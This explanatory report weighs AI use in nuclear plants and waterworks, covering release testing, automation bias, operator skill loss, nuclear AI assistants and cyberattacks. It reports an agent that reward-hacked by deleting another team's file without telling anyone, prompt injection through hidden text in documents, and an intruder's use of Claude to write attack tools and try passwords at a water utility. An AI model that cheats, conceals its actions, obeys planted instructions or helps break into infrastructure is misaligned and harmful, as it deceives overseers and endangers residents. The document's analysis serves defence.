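Developers of consumer chatbots test each new version before release, but they don't wait for thousands of failure-free trials. After release, they watch what goes wrong and correct it quickly, and they tell users to check important answers. Many plans for AI in reactors and waterworks also rely on a person to check the output, although that person is a trained operator.

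### How a chatbot reaches the public

A developer first runs a new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and reports its average scores. Red-teamers then try to make it misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 red-teaming competition in which attackers got past the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. Developers usually fix the worst problems red-teamers find and accept that some attacks will still work.

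The company may then give the new version to a small share of its users and compare their ratings with those of users still on the old one. Companies test recommenders, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people, in much the same way, but measure clicks or viewing time. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000 and the trial covers a million conversations a day, users will run into it about 100 times a day, so the company should soon hear about it.

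When an update goes wrong, a company can restore the old version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said its benchmark tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

This method suits a product whose mistakes are mostly minor and easy to correct. A plant differs on at least seven points.

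| Point | Consumer chatbot or recommender | AI that affects a reactor or waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mostly the person who chose to use it | Residents who may not know it exists |
| Reversibility | The user can ask again | Nobody can recall tap water or quickly clean contaminated land |
| Average or worst case | A high average score counts as success | The worst flood or accident matters most |
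| Versions | New ones appear every few weeks | One version runs until staff have assessed the next |
| Independent approval | Usually none before release | A regulator reviews important changes to a reactor |
| Traceability | Users rarely know what produced an answer | Staff must be able to reconstruct what the system read and did |
| Who checks | The user | Independent engineers before use, and operators during it |

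The right-hand column describes nuclear practice better than water practice. The owner of a US reactor can change safety equipment without NRC approval only if a documented evaluation finds that the change has no more than a minimal effect on risk. A waterworks may not need anyone's approval for its dosing software. Most published safety data on consumer AI come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Gray Swan runs independent tests but can't stop a release.

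A high average score can hide dangerous failures. A model that sets a safe chlorine dose in 99.9% of hours would look excellent on a benchmark, but its dose would be unsafe for nearly nine hours a year. If those hours all fell during one flood, a town could drink a night's worth of badly disinfected water.

A waterworks also can't test a new model on just 1% of its customers, because everyone drinks from the same pipes. The nearest substitute is a pilot plant that sends its water to the sewer, as Drayton Valley's did. And a plant makes too few decisions for rare faults to show up in use. A popular chatbot may have a million conversations in an hour, but a model that sets one dose an hour would take 114 years to make a million decisions.

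Consumer models change quickly too. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five new models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A plant that switched to each new release would no longer be able to rely on the evidence it had gathered on the previous version.

### What the providers allow

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) forbid "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and these areas include critical infrastructure and product safety components. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers the company's ChatGPT agent, also forbids automated decisions in the management of critical infrastructure without human involvement.

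Other providers set different limits. Meta's 2024 policy for its Llama 3.1 models is stricter, and forbids using them to operate critical infrastructure or for "nuclear industries or applications". Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids using its models to disrupt infrastructure such as waterworks. It requires human review for some high-risk uses in fields such as law, healthcare and finance, but doesn't mention running a plant. Google's policy of December 2024 restricts automated decisions in employment, healthcare and similar fields, but doesn't name infrastructure. Providers revise these policies often, so a plant's owner would have to check the current version.

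OpenAI's wording doesn't specify what counts as review, so an operator who presses a button every two minutes to approve the dose a chatbot recommends is arguably reviewing it. The policies are conditions of sale. They don't cover the small dosing models that waterworks build for themselves, and they contain little information about how often a model will be wrong.

### A cheating rate beside a safety integrity level

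One of Gray Swan's tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that the testers repeat every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

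The published result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Some of these averages would fall within the SIL ranges if they were probabilities of failure on demand.

| Model | Runs with cheating | SIL range containing the same number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | SIL 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | SIL 1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | None |

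Treating GPT-6.2 Astra as a SIL 2 component would be a serious mistake. A SIL describes how often a complete safety function, including its sensors and valves, fails to act when the plant needs it. Gray Swan's count of cheating on ordinary computer tasks doesn't measure this, because a model can miscalculate a chlorine dose without cheating and may cheat without making the plant unsafe.

The average also depends on which scenarios the testers chose. An average of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If a plant's task resembled that one scenario, 20% would be the better estimate. Gray Swan didn't choose its scenarios to match how often situations arise in a waterworks, and testers learn little about one scenario from repeated runs of another. Even 125 independent runs without any cheating would only rule out rates above 2.4% at 95%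 confidence.

A low measured rate also wouldn't meet the SIL requirements for how engineers develop the equipment.

The test is still useful for rejecting models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a habit of cheating would matter more where more is at stake. InternetUA reports some support for this from an August 2026 study by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. A plant's owner could reasonably refuse any model with a high rate of cheating, even for office work, but a low rate should not count as permission to use the model.

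### How long people need

A person who checks an AI needs time to notice an error and act. The nuclear industry has for decades estimated how time affects operators' ability to diagnose a problem. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), written for the NRC, estimates the chance that a control room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time after a clear signal.

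| Time since the signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

These estimates rest largely on expert judgement and cover only diagnosis, after which the crew still has to carry out the right action. Even so, they show why a crew with ten minutes is a much weaker safeguard than one with half an hour. Under Britain's safety principles for nuclear sites, automatic protection should likewise handle fast faults without human help for about 30 minutes.

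The handbook measures diagnosis time from a clear signal, but an AI's mistake may not produce one. If a dosing model's estimate of river water quality is wrong and every reading looks normal, the crew may not know there is anything to diagnose.

In the earlier example of a surge in demand, water with too little chlorine began to leave the tank after about ten minutes and flowed for 20 minutes, even if the dose went up at once. If an operator took half an hour to notice and correct the dose, the under-chlorinated water would flow for 50 minutes. No reasonable amount of training would let a person prevent this harm, so the plant needs an automatic guard.

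Takeover times also vary widely between people. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These times don't apply directly to plant operators, who usually have longer than drivers but must understand a more complicated situation. Operators' times probably vary widely too, and a designer who plans for the average operator will leave the slower ones too little time.

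### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

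Experienced professionals make the same kind of mistake as students in a laboratory. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
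| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They could check the scan themselves, just as an operator can check the plant's instruments.

People have little reason to look for errors in a machine that is nearly always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, had people watch an automatic engine monitor while doing two other tasks. Participants caught 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. They did well when watching the monitor was their only task, but control room operators usually have other tasks too.

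If *e* is the share of an AI's outputs that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors that people catch, the share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught is:

u = e × (1 − c)

Suppose an early model is wrong 10% of the time and wary staff catch 90% of its errors, so one output in 100 is an uncaught error. A later model is wrong only 1% of the time, but staff have come to trust it and catch only half of its errors, so the rate is one in 200. The tenfold improvement in the model has only halved the uncaught errors. An owner who assumed that staff would still catch 90% would expect one in 1,000.

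Swain and Guttmann assume that a person who checks a colleague's routine work against written instructions misses about one error in ten. Until a plant has measured how many AI errors its own staff miss, it is sensible to assume that they catch at most nine in ten.

### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

The experiments above suggest that more automation improves normal performance but leaves people worse prepared for its failures. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found the same pattern. The harm was clearest when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information.

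It isn't settled whether licensed reactor operators show the same trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested professional operators in a full-scale plant simulator and did not find it. Professionals work in crews, follow written procedures and train regularly, which might protect them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Their objection matters because a crew that does well while the automation works may still miss its mistakes. No comparable experiment with waterworks operators seems to exist.

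The information operators receive can mislead them, as it did in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The crew took more than two hours to shut a backup valve and stop the leak.

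Alarm overload also contributed to an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. An AI that groups related alarms could reduce such overload, but one that adds doubtful warnings would make it worse.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks a waterworks every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year, and the plant has four real faults a year. The model catches 99% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of its checks. Staff would get about 350 false alarms and four true ones. Because 98.9% of the alarms would be false, staff would soon learn to ignore them. If the developers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about one alarm in ten would be real, and staff would have a much better reason to investigate each one.

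### Loss of skill

Operators who seldom run a process by hand may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying skills were still fairly good, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that plant staff will retain manual skills, such as turning valves, longer than the ability to work out which valve needs turning.

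The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

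Nuclear plants have a good defence against this because their operators train regularly in simulators, where instructors can switch off the automation or make it give wrong advice. Most small waterworks have no simulator. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to nuclear simulators for training and analysis.

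404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a US plan for less than 5% human intervention in normal operations. Operators would get less practice under this plan. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, a critic named Kneese fears that an AI will miss a problem when no specialised staff are there to step in.

### Language models at US nuclear plants

Tools much like consumer chatbots are already common at American reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that companies had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted. Plants adopted it largely to help with paperwork, since they have to document their response to every problem, from cracked pavement to a reactor fault, and experienced staff are retiring.

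The best-known tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes its two parts. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of past events at other plants. For example, an engineer dealing with a leaking pump seal can find reports of the same problem elsewhere, even if they use different words for it.

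The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) uses models trained on 53 million pages of NRC documents to find relevant passages, then writes an answer from them. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, shows that industry bodies kept control of the pilot. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsored it, EPRI managed it, and several power companies sat on the oversight committee. Austin warns that every screenshot in the slides is "unverified output".

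According to IEEE Spectrum, NIVA and a rival from Nuclearn report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, says AI will not make operating decisions in either the short or the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), he says the aim is to help workers do more and never to replace them. The limit on AI's role seems to come from the companies' caution and the general nuclear rules, since the NRC has no rule specifically about language models in plants.

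General office AI tools are spreading alongside the specialised ones. Burkett (2025) reports in *AI at work* that Southern Nuclear employees have built their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot and documented thousands of uses, including some in maintenance and operations. But a speaker in an article by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), whose supercomputer helped train NIVA's search models, warns that "you can't just use any consumer AI model" in nuclear work. Southern Nuclear's experience suggests that plants will use consumer models anyway for tasks that seem harmless.

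### How staff check the answers

NIVA puts citations in its answers so that staff can open the original records. Nuclearn's software drafts routine documents, which employees review and sign. Co-founder Bradley Fox says in *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* that "liability always falls with a person." Plants can choose how much the software automates, and when the model's confidence is low, the software sends the question back to a person.

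These are better checks than a consumer chatbot's general warning. A citation lets an engineer compare an answer with its source in a few minutes, but it doesn't show what the answer left out. If NIVA finds four reports of a pump failure and misses a fifth that describes the dangerous failure, all four citations will be correct and checking them won't reveal the omission. The students in the flying experiment made the same error of omission when their aid gave no alert. A cited document may also be an old revision or apply to a different reactor.

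Sending questions back to staff when the model's confidence is low catches mistakes only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. A mistake made with high confidence isn't sent back, and it reaches the reviewer in a well-written document that they have little reason to doubt. Signing the document makes the reviewer responsible for it but doesn't help them find the mistake.

None of the companies appears to have published an error rate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that field-testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no count of questions or mistakes. If a plant's staff ask 100 questions a week and 2% of the answers are wrong, they will get 104 wrong answers a year. Staff who catch 90% of them will miss about ten, while staff who do only as well as the very experienced radiologists will miss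 more than 50. A plant could measure how many errors its staff catch by mixing a few known wrong answers in with real ones, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on them.

The risks will increase when Atomic Canyon adds a troubleshooting assistant, due to be piloted in late 2026. Nuclear Engineering International says the assistant will suggest likely causes of equipment failures and guide staff through complex problems step by step. Engineers are supposed to check its citations before acting on its advice. The assistant will still have no control over equipment, but advice about a safety pump belongs in the regulators' region three, where an undetected error could be serious.

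Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID divides the work more safely. Physics-based models find the fault, as Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes, and a second program lays out the reasoning in a fixed structure. A language model then explains it to the operators in plain words. The language model can still explain the fault badly, but it does not diagnose the fault, and engineers can check the part of the system that does by conventional means.

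### What the guidance for operational technology expects of people

CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because the models can invent plausible but false answers that mislead the people who have to decide. This risk applies to advice as well as control, but the agencies don't rule out advice. NIVA and Nuclearn's tools therefore fit the guidance, provided that staff actually make the decisions.

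The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, and where AI changes the control logic, they want defined points at which a person must step in. They list better safety, reliability and trust among the benefits but cite no measurements of how often operators catch errors. They also warn that heavy reliance on AI can make staff miss what the AI misses and forget how to run equipment by hand, which would leave them less able to catch its mistakes or take over.

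Some of the advice would help with this. Staff should learn to check an AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses, and should know what to do if its output is wrong. Owners should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, as in the waterworks calculation above. They should also log the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The agencies say it is an open question whether tools that explain a model's output are good enough for operational technology.

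Much of the guidance assumes an owner with engineers to spare.

### Waterworks with one operator

EPA counts about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, and more than nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. Many have one or two operators, who may also read meters and repair pipes. One operator working 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the week, and human review during the remaining hours means phoning someone at home.

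AI could help most at these sites because nobody else is watching overnight, but human checks are also least useful there. A lone operator has no colleague to question a doubtful reading, and a certified operator on standby who is a 25-minute drive away can't correct a dose within ten minutes.

Several small waterworks could share a remote control room, much as one operator might oversee several microreactors. This works well when faults are independent. Suppose one person watches 20 waterworks and each alarm takes half an hour to resolve. If a storm sets off alarms at ten of them within an hour, that person has five hours of work from a single hour's alarms. The dosing models are also most likely to be wrong during a storm.

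Small systems need arrangements that don't depend on someone spotting the error in time. The most important is an automatic shut-off driven by a separate chlorine sensor, with enough stored water to make the shut-off safe. Operators can also do their daily chlorine test and record the result before looking at the model's estimate, because an estimate already on the screen is easy to copy. Walkerton's operators invented readings for years even without an estimate to copy.

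Water treatment has no obvious counterpart to NIVA, so an operator with a question may well ask a consumer chatbot. Suppose the operator needs to raise the chlorine residual by 1 milligram per litre in a tank of a million litres, which takes 1 kilogram of chlorine. The plant's chlorine solution is 12.5% chlorine by weight, so the tank needs 8 kilograms of it. A chatbot that overlooked the concentration would recommend 1 kilogram, an eighth of the correct amount. An operator who does such sums every week would notice the mistake, but one who stopped doing them when the chatbot arrived might not. A chlorine test before the water leaves the tank would reveal it to either of them.

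## Whether AI makes a plant easier to attack or easier to defend

Operators struggle to catch some AI mistakes even when nobody causes them deliberately. An attacker looks for the most harmful mistakes and tries to cause them when staff are least able to respond. Critics say AI gives attackers more ways into a plant and lets less skilled people attack it. Supporters reply that plants are already under attack, and that a model comparing many readings at once may detect a false reading that operators would miss.

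### Why reliability figures don't cover attacks

The failure formulas assume that safeguards fail by chance. An attacker who can reach two separate safeguards can switch them off together, however rarely both would fail by accident. The earlier calculation of shared sensor faults showed how much a common cause adds to the risk, and an attacker can create such a cause deliberately.

Random testing has the same weakness. Suppose a dosing model mishandles one in 100,000 of the situations that arise naturally. It has about a 95% chance of passing 4,603 random tests without a failure, and that result would support a pfd of 0.001 with 99% confidence. But an attacker who finds one of the mishandled situations and can reproduce it in the model's inputs can make the model fail at will.

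An owner could try to add attacks to the earlier formula:

h = d × pfd + a × s

Here *a* is the number of serious attacks a year and *s* is the chance that an attack gets past every safeguard. With two demands a year and a pfd of 0.001, accidents cause 0.002 harmful events a year. One serious attack every 20 years, with an even chance of success, adds 0.025, more than 12 times as much. Engineers can estimate *d* and pfd from records and tests, but a past with few attacks is a poor guide to *a*, because attackers return to methods that work. They can also use one method at many sites. If 25 waterworks ran the same model, a single attacker might make all 25 fail in one week, which would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

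Attackers have already reached safety equipment and damaged industrial machinery without needing AI. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, now called Triton, in the controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. The intrusion was discovered because it accidentally made the controllers stop the plant. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while operators' screens showed normal readings.

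### What AI adds to the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider could enter or influence it. An AI system adds its sensor inputs, its training data, the documents it reads and the connections that carry them.

False sensor data can mislead any controller. A model that compares dozens of readings may be harder to fool with one false value than a controller that uses a single reading. But the model has more inputs to protect, and staff find it harder to tell whether an odd output results from an attack, a fault or a sensible response to unusual water.

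Tampering with training data is harder to notice because the program's code stays the same and the harm may not appear for months. A model that keeps learning during use is more exposed than one that doesn't, since it may gradually learn to treat falsified readings as normal. CISA and its partner agencies also warn about data theft. To train a model, an owner often gathers years of plant data in one place, and a thief could use the data to plan an attack on particular equipment.

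Language models add the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) gives emails, suppliers' invoices and customers' requests as examples. At a plant, the text might be a supplier's manual. The hidden instructions could make a tool that only answers questions give a bad answer, or make an agent change maintenance schedules if it has permission to do so. The FBI advises owners to build any system that reads untrusted material so that it can't alter records or settings without human validation. People approve many wrong suggestions, so it is safer still not to let the tool make such changes at all.

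Vendors often need a connection to the plant to supply an AI system with data, repair it or retrain it. One supplier may set up many plants in the same way. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) notes that victims had similar network arrangements provided by third parties, which could let attackers repeat a successful attack elsewhere.

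AI also gives owners a reason to link office and plant networks that used to be separate. In the experiment on Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, the control loop ran through computers in two other states. Such a link is much riskier if it can carry commands into the plant than if it only carries readings out.

### Oldsmar and Monterrey

The best-known report of an attack on a waterworks comes from Oldsmar, a Florida town of about 15,000 people. On 5 February 2021 an operator saw the pointer move across the screen and raise the set point for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back at once. Waterworks add a little lye to make water less acidic, but a large amount can burn people. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that acidity monitors would have raised an alarm before then.

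The Oldsmar incident may not have been an attack. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called it a "non-event" and blamed an employee's mistake. The FBI said it couldn't confirm that a targeted intrusion had started it. The incident still appears in lists of attacks. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) has a table that includes an event, almost certainly Oldsmar, as sabotage of unknown cause.

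No AI was involved in this case, but a plant using AI would need the same safeguard. The control software accepted a dose 111 times the normal one. A fixed upper limit would have blocked it whether it came from a hacker, a careless employee or a faulty model.

The evidence from Monterrey, in Mexico, is much better. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion in January 2026 at the utility that runs the area's water supply and drainage. The unknown attacker was already using two commercial AI services to break into Mexican government bodies. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them.

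Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. It planned steps, wrote attack programs and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and produced reports in Spanish. Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the plant's equipment, and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in such equipment. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the plant's network.

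Dragos concluded that the AI had added no new ways to attack industrial equipment. The methods were already public, but the AI supplied knowledge that the attacker seemed to lack and produced tools in hours that would once have taken days or weeks. The company argues that barriers such as firewalls and passwords are still necessary but no longer enough, so utilities must also watch for intruders inside their networks. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, but its argument is reasonable because only a single password kept the attacker out of the server, and a weaker one might have failed.

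At Monterrey, the attacker was the one using AI. A waterworks that does not use AI avoids prompt injection and tampered training data, but it still has to defend itself against attackers who do.

### The attacks and warnings of 2026

Most of this year's problems at American waterworks started with poorly protected controllers. In April, EPA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting equipment common in drinking-water and wastewater plants, and in some cases disrupting it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a water system that had to stop pumping at one station and switch to manual operation.

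The attacks grew in the summer. CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers most often got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA says they changed passwords to lock operators out, and that some communities had to boil their water. The FBI received reports of flooding and lost pressure. AI can help attackers find exposed equipment faster, but they don't need it to exploit weaknesses like these.

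The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. AI lets them combine small weaknesses much faster than a person could. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. Neither agency gives a count, so it is hard to tell how many of these attacks came near physical equipment.

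Britain added a cyberattack on water infrastructure to its National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) mentions the rapid spread of AI as background. In the register's scenario, destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its own equipment, and recovery takes several months. Muncaster (2026), in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, gives the likelihood as 5–25% and the impact as "moderate", a grade that covers up to 200 deaths and 400 other casualties. The register is a planning tool, so these figures aren't a forecast. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, does forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

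Nuclear plants face stricter security rules than waterworks. The NRC requires reactor owners to protect their systems against cyberattack. Under the 2018 water infrastructure law, larger US water systems certify their own risk assessments to EPA. The assessments are voluntary for smaller systems, which make up 81% of community systems. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the systems EPA had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic requirements of this law. EPA's inspector general checked 1,062 large systems in 2024 and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which together serve about 26.6 million people. In 2023, EPA told states to include the security of plant controls in their regular inspections, but withdrew the instruction seven months later after a legal challenge.

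### Detecting false signals at Purdue

AI could help defend a plant because an intruder who gets past the firewall may still leave traces in the physical readings. For example, a falsified reactor power reading may no longer match the control rod positions and the neutron detector readings.

Dahm, Vasili and colleagues tested this idea on PUR-1 while it was running. They staged eight events around an emergency shutdown, including one in which the shutdown worked normally. In others it was unavailable because of a simulated attack or an ordinary malfunction. The team also falsified one, two or three of the signals sent to a remote monitoring station, and flooded the network with traffic at two intensities. Combinations of these events gave one normal system state and 13 abnormal ones.

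The data came to more than 13.8 million readings from the reactor and its network, about 3% of them abnormal. Three models each answered a yes-or-no question, so that together they could separate normal running from trouble, and attacks from malfunctions. The best method was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The team scored it with F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are true, with recall, the share of abnormal readings that the model catches:

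F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The random forest scored 100% in most tests, which is impressive for a live reactor, whose signals are noisier than a simulator's. Separating attacks from malfunctions is also useful, because the two can look alike. A computer worm at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2003 and an equipment fault at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 2006 each overloaded a network and left devices unresponsive.

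However, the team assumed that an attacker couldn't alter the field sensors or the AI. The models also learned from staged attacks, so the scores don't measure how well they would detect a kind of attack that nobody had staged. Network data made the models more accurate, but the floods of traffic made those data hard to collect and synchronise, so the detector could become less accurate during an attack.

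A related study, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025), needed no examples of attacks for training. It trained recurrent neural networks, which suit data that change over time, on eight signals from PUR-1 in normal running, and used their predictions in an anomaly detector. In tests on replay attacks, in which old readings stand in for current ones, the system detected false data with more than 93% accuracy and less than 1% false positives, and identified which signals were false.

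Replayed readings are hard to spot because they are genuine readings recorded earlier. The paper cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that one standard statistical detector may eventually raise alarms hardly more often during a replay than when there is no attack. Adding a small secret variation to the process helps, because old recordings won't contain it. However, this makes control slightly worse, whereas the Purdue method doesn't change the process.

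The method still misses small falsifications. The researchers consider a false reading very close to the true one harmless, because an attacker has to move it further to do damage. This is true only while the plant has some safety margin. Suppose a detector ignores errors of up to 0.1 milligrams per litre in a chlorine reading and the minimum safe residual is 0.5. At a reading of 0.7 the real value is still safe, but at 0.55 it could be as low as 0.45 without an alarm. The researchers also say that without data from real attacks, nobody can properly measure how many the method would miss.

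### The SWaT testbed and how researchers score detectors

Researchers in water treatment have a shared test that nuclear researchers lack. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2016) reports data from 51 of its sensors and actuators over 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the team attacked it 36 times during the other four.

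Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, trained two detectors on days of normal operation and tested them on the remaining days. One, a neural network, had 98% precision and 68% recall, for an F1 of 0.80. The other, an older statistical method, had almost the same F1, with slightly higher recall and lower precision.

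Many later papers reported higher scores, but part of the improvement came from a generous scoring method called point adjustment. Under this method, a detector that raises an alarm at any moment during an attack gets credit for the whole attack. This is partly reasonable, because one alarm may be enough to alert staff, but it strongly favours detectors that raise alarms at random. Suppose a detector ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random in 1% of seconds. During a ten-minute attack, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If attacks fill 12% of the test period, as they roughly do in SWaT, this detector gets an F1 of about 0.96 with point adjustment and about 0.02 without it.

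Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed the same thing with real data in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. Random scores reached an adjusted F1 of about 0.97 on SWaT, beating several published methods. A waterworks should therefore ask a vendor how many separate attacks the detector caught, how quickly it caught them, and how many false alarms it gave per week of normal operation.

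### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a fairly scored detector will be less useful at a real plant than in testing, because real attacks are rare. Attacks took up about an eighth of SWaT's test period. Inoue's neural network wrongly flagged roughly 0.16% of the normal readings, which hardly mattered in the test because attacks were so common. If a plant checked once a minute with the same error rate, it would get about 850 false alarms a year.

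A somewhat better detector might have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If it checks for attacks once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, it will raise about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If there is one real attack that year and the detector catches it, about 0.2% of the alarms will be true.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,256 | 0.02% |
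| 0.1% | 526 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 53 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 16% |

One attack a year is a pessimistic assumption for most plants. If a plant is attacked once in ten years, the 0.1% detector gives more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one. At half an hour each, staff would spend about 260 hours a year investigating them, and operators who see so many false alarms may miss the real one.

A plant can reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row. Two consecutive false alarms would happen about once in two years if they were independent, but often they aren't, because a dirty sensor that causes one will probably cause another a minute later. It is better to confirm an alarm with a different source, such as unusual network traffic, as in the live-reactor experiment, or a chlorine test that an operator does by hand.

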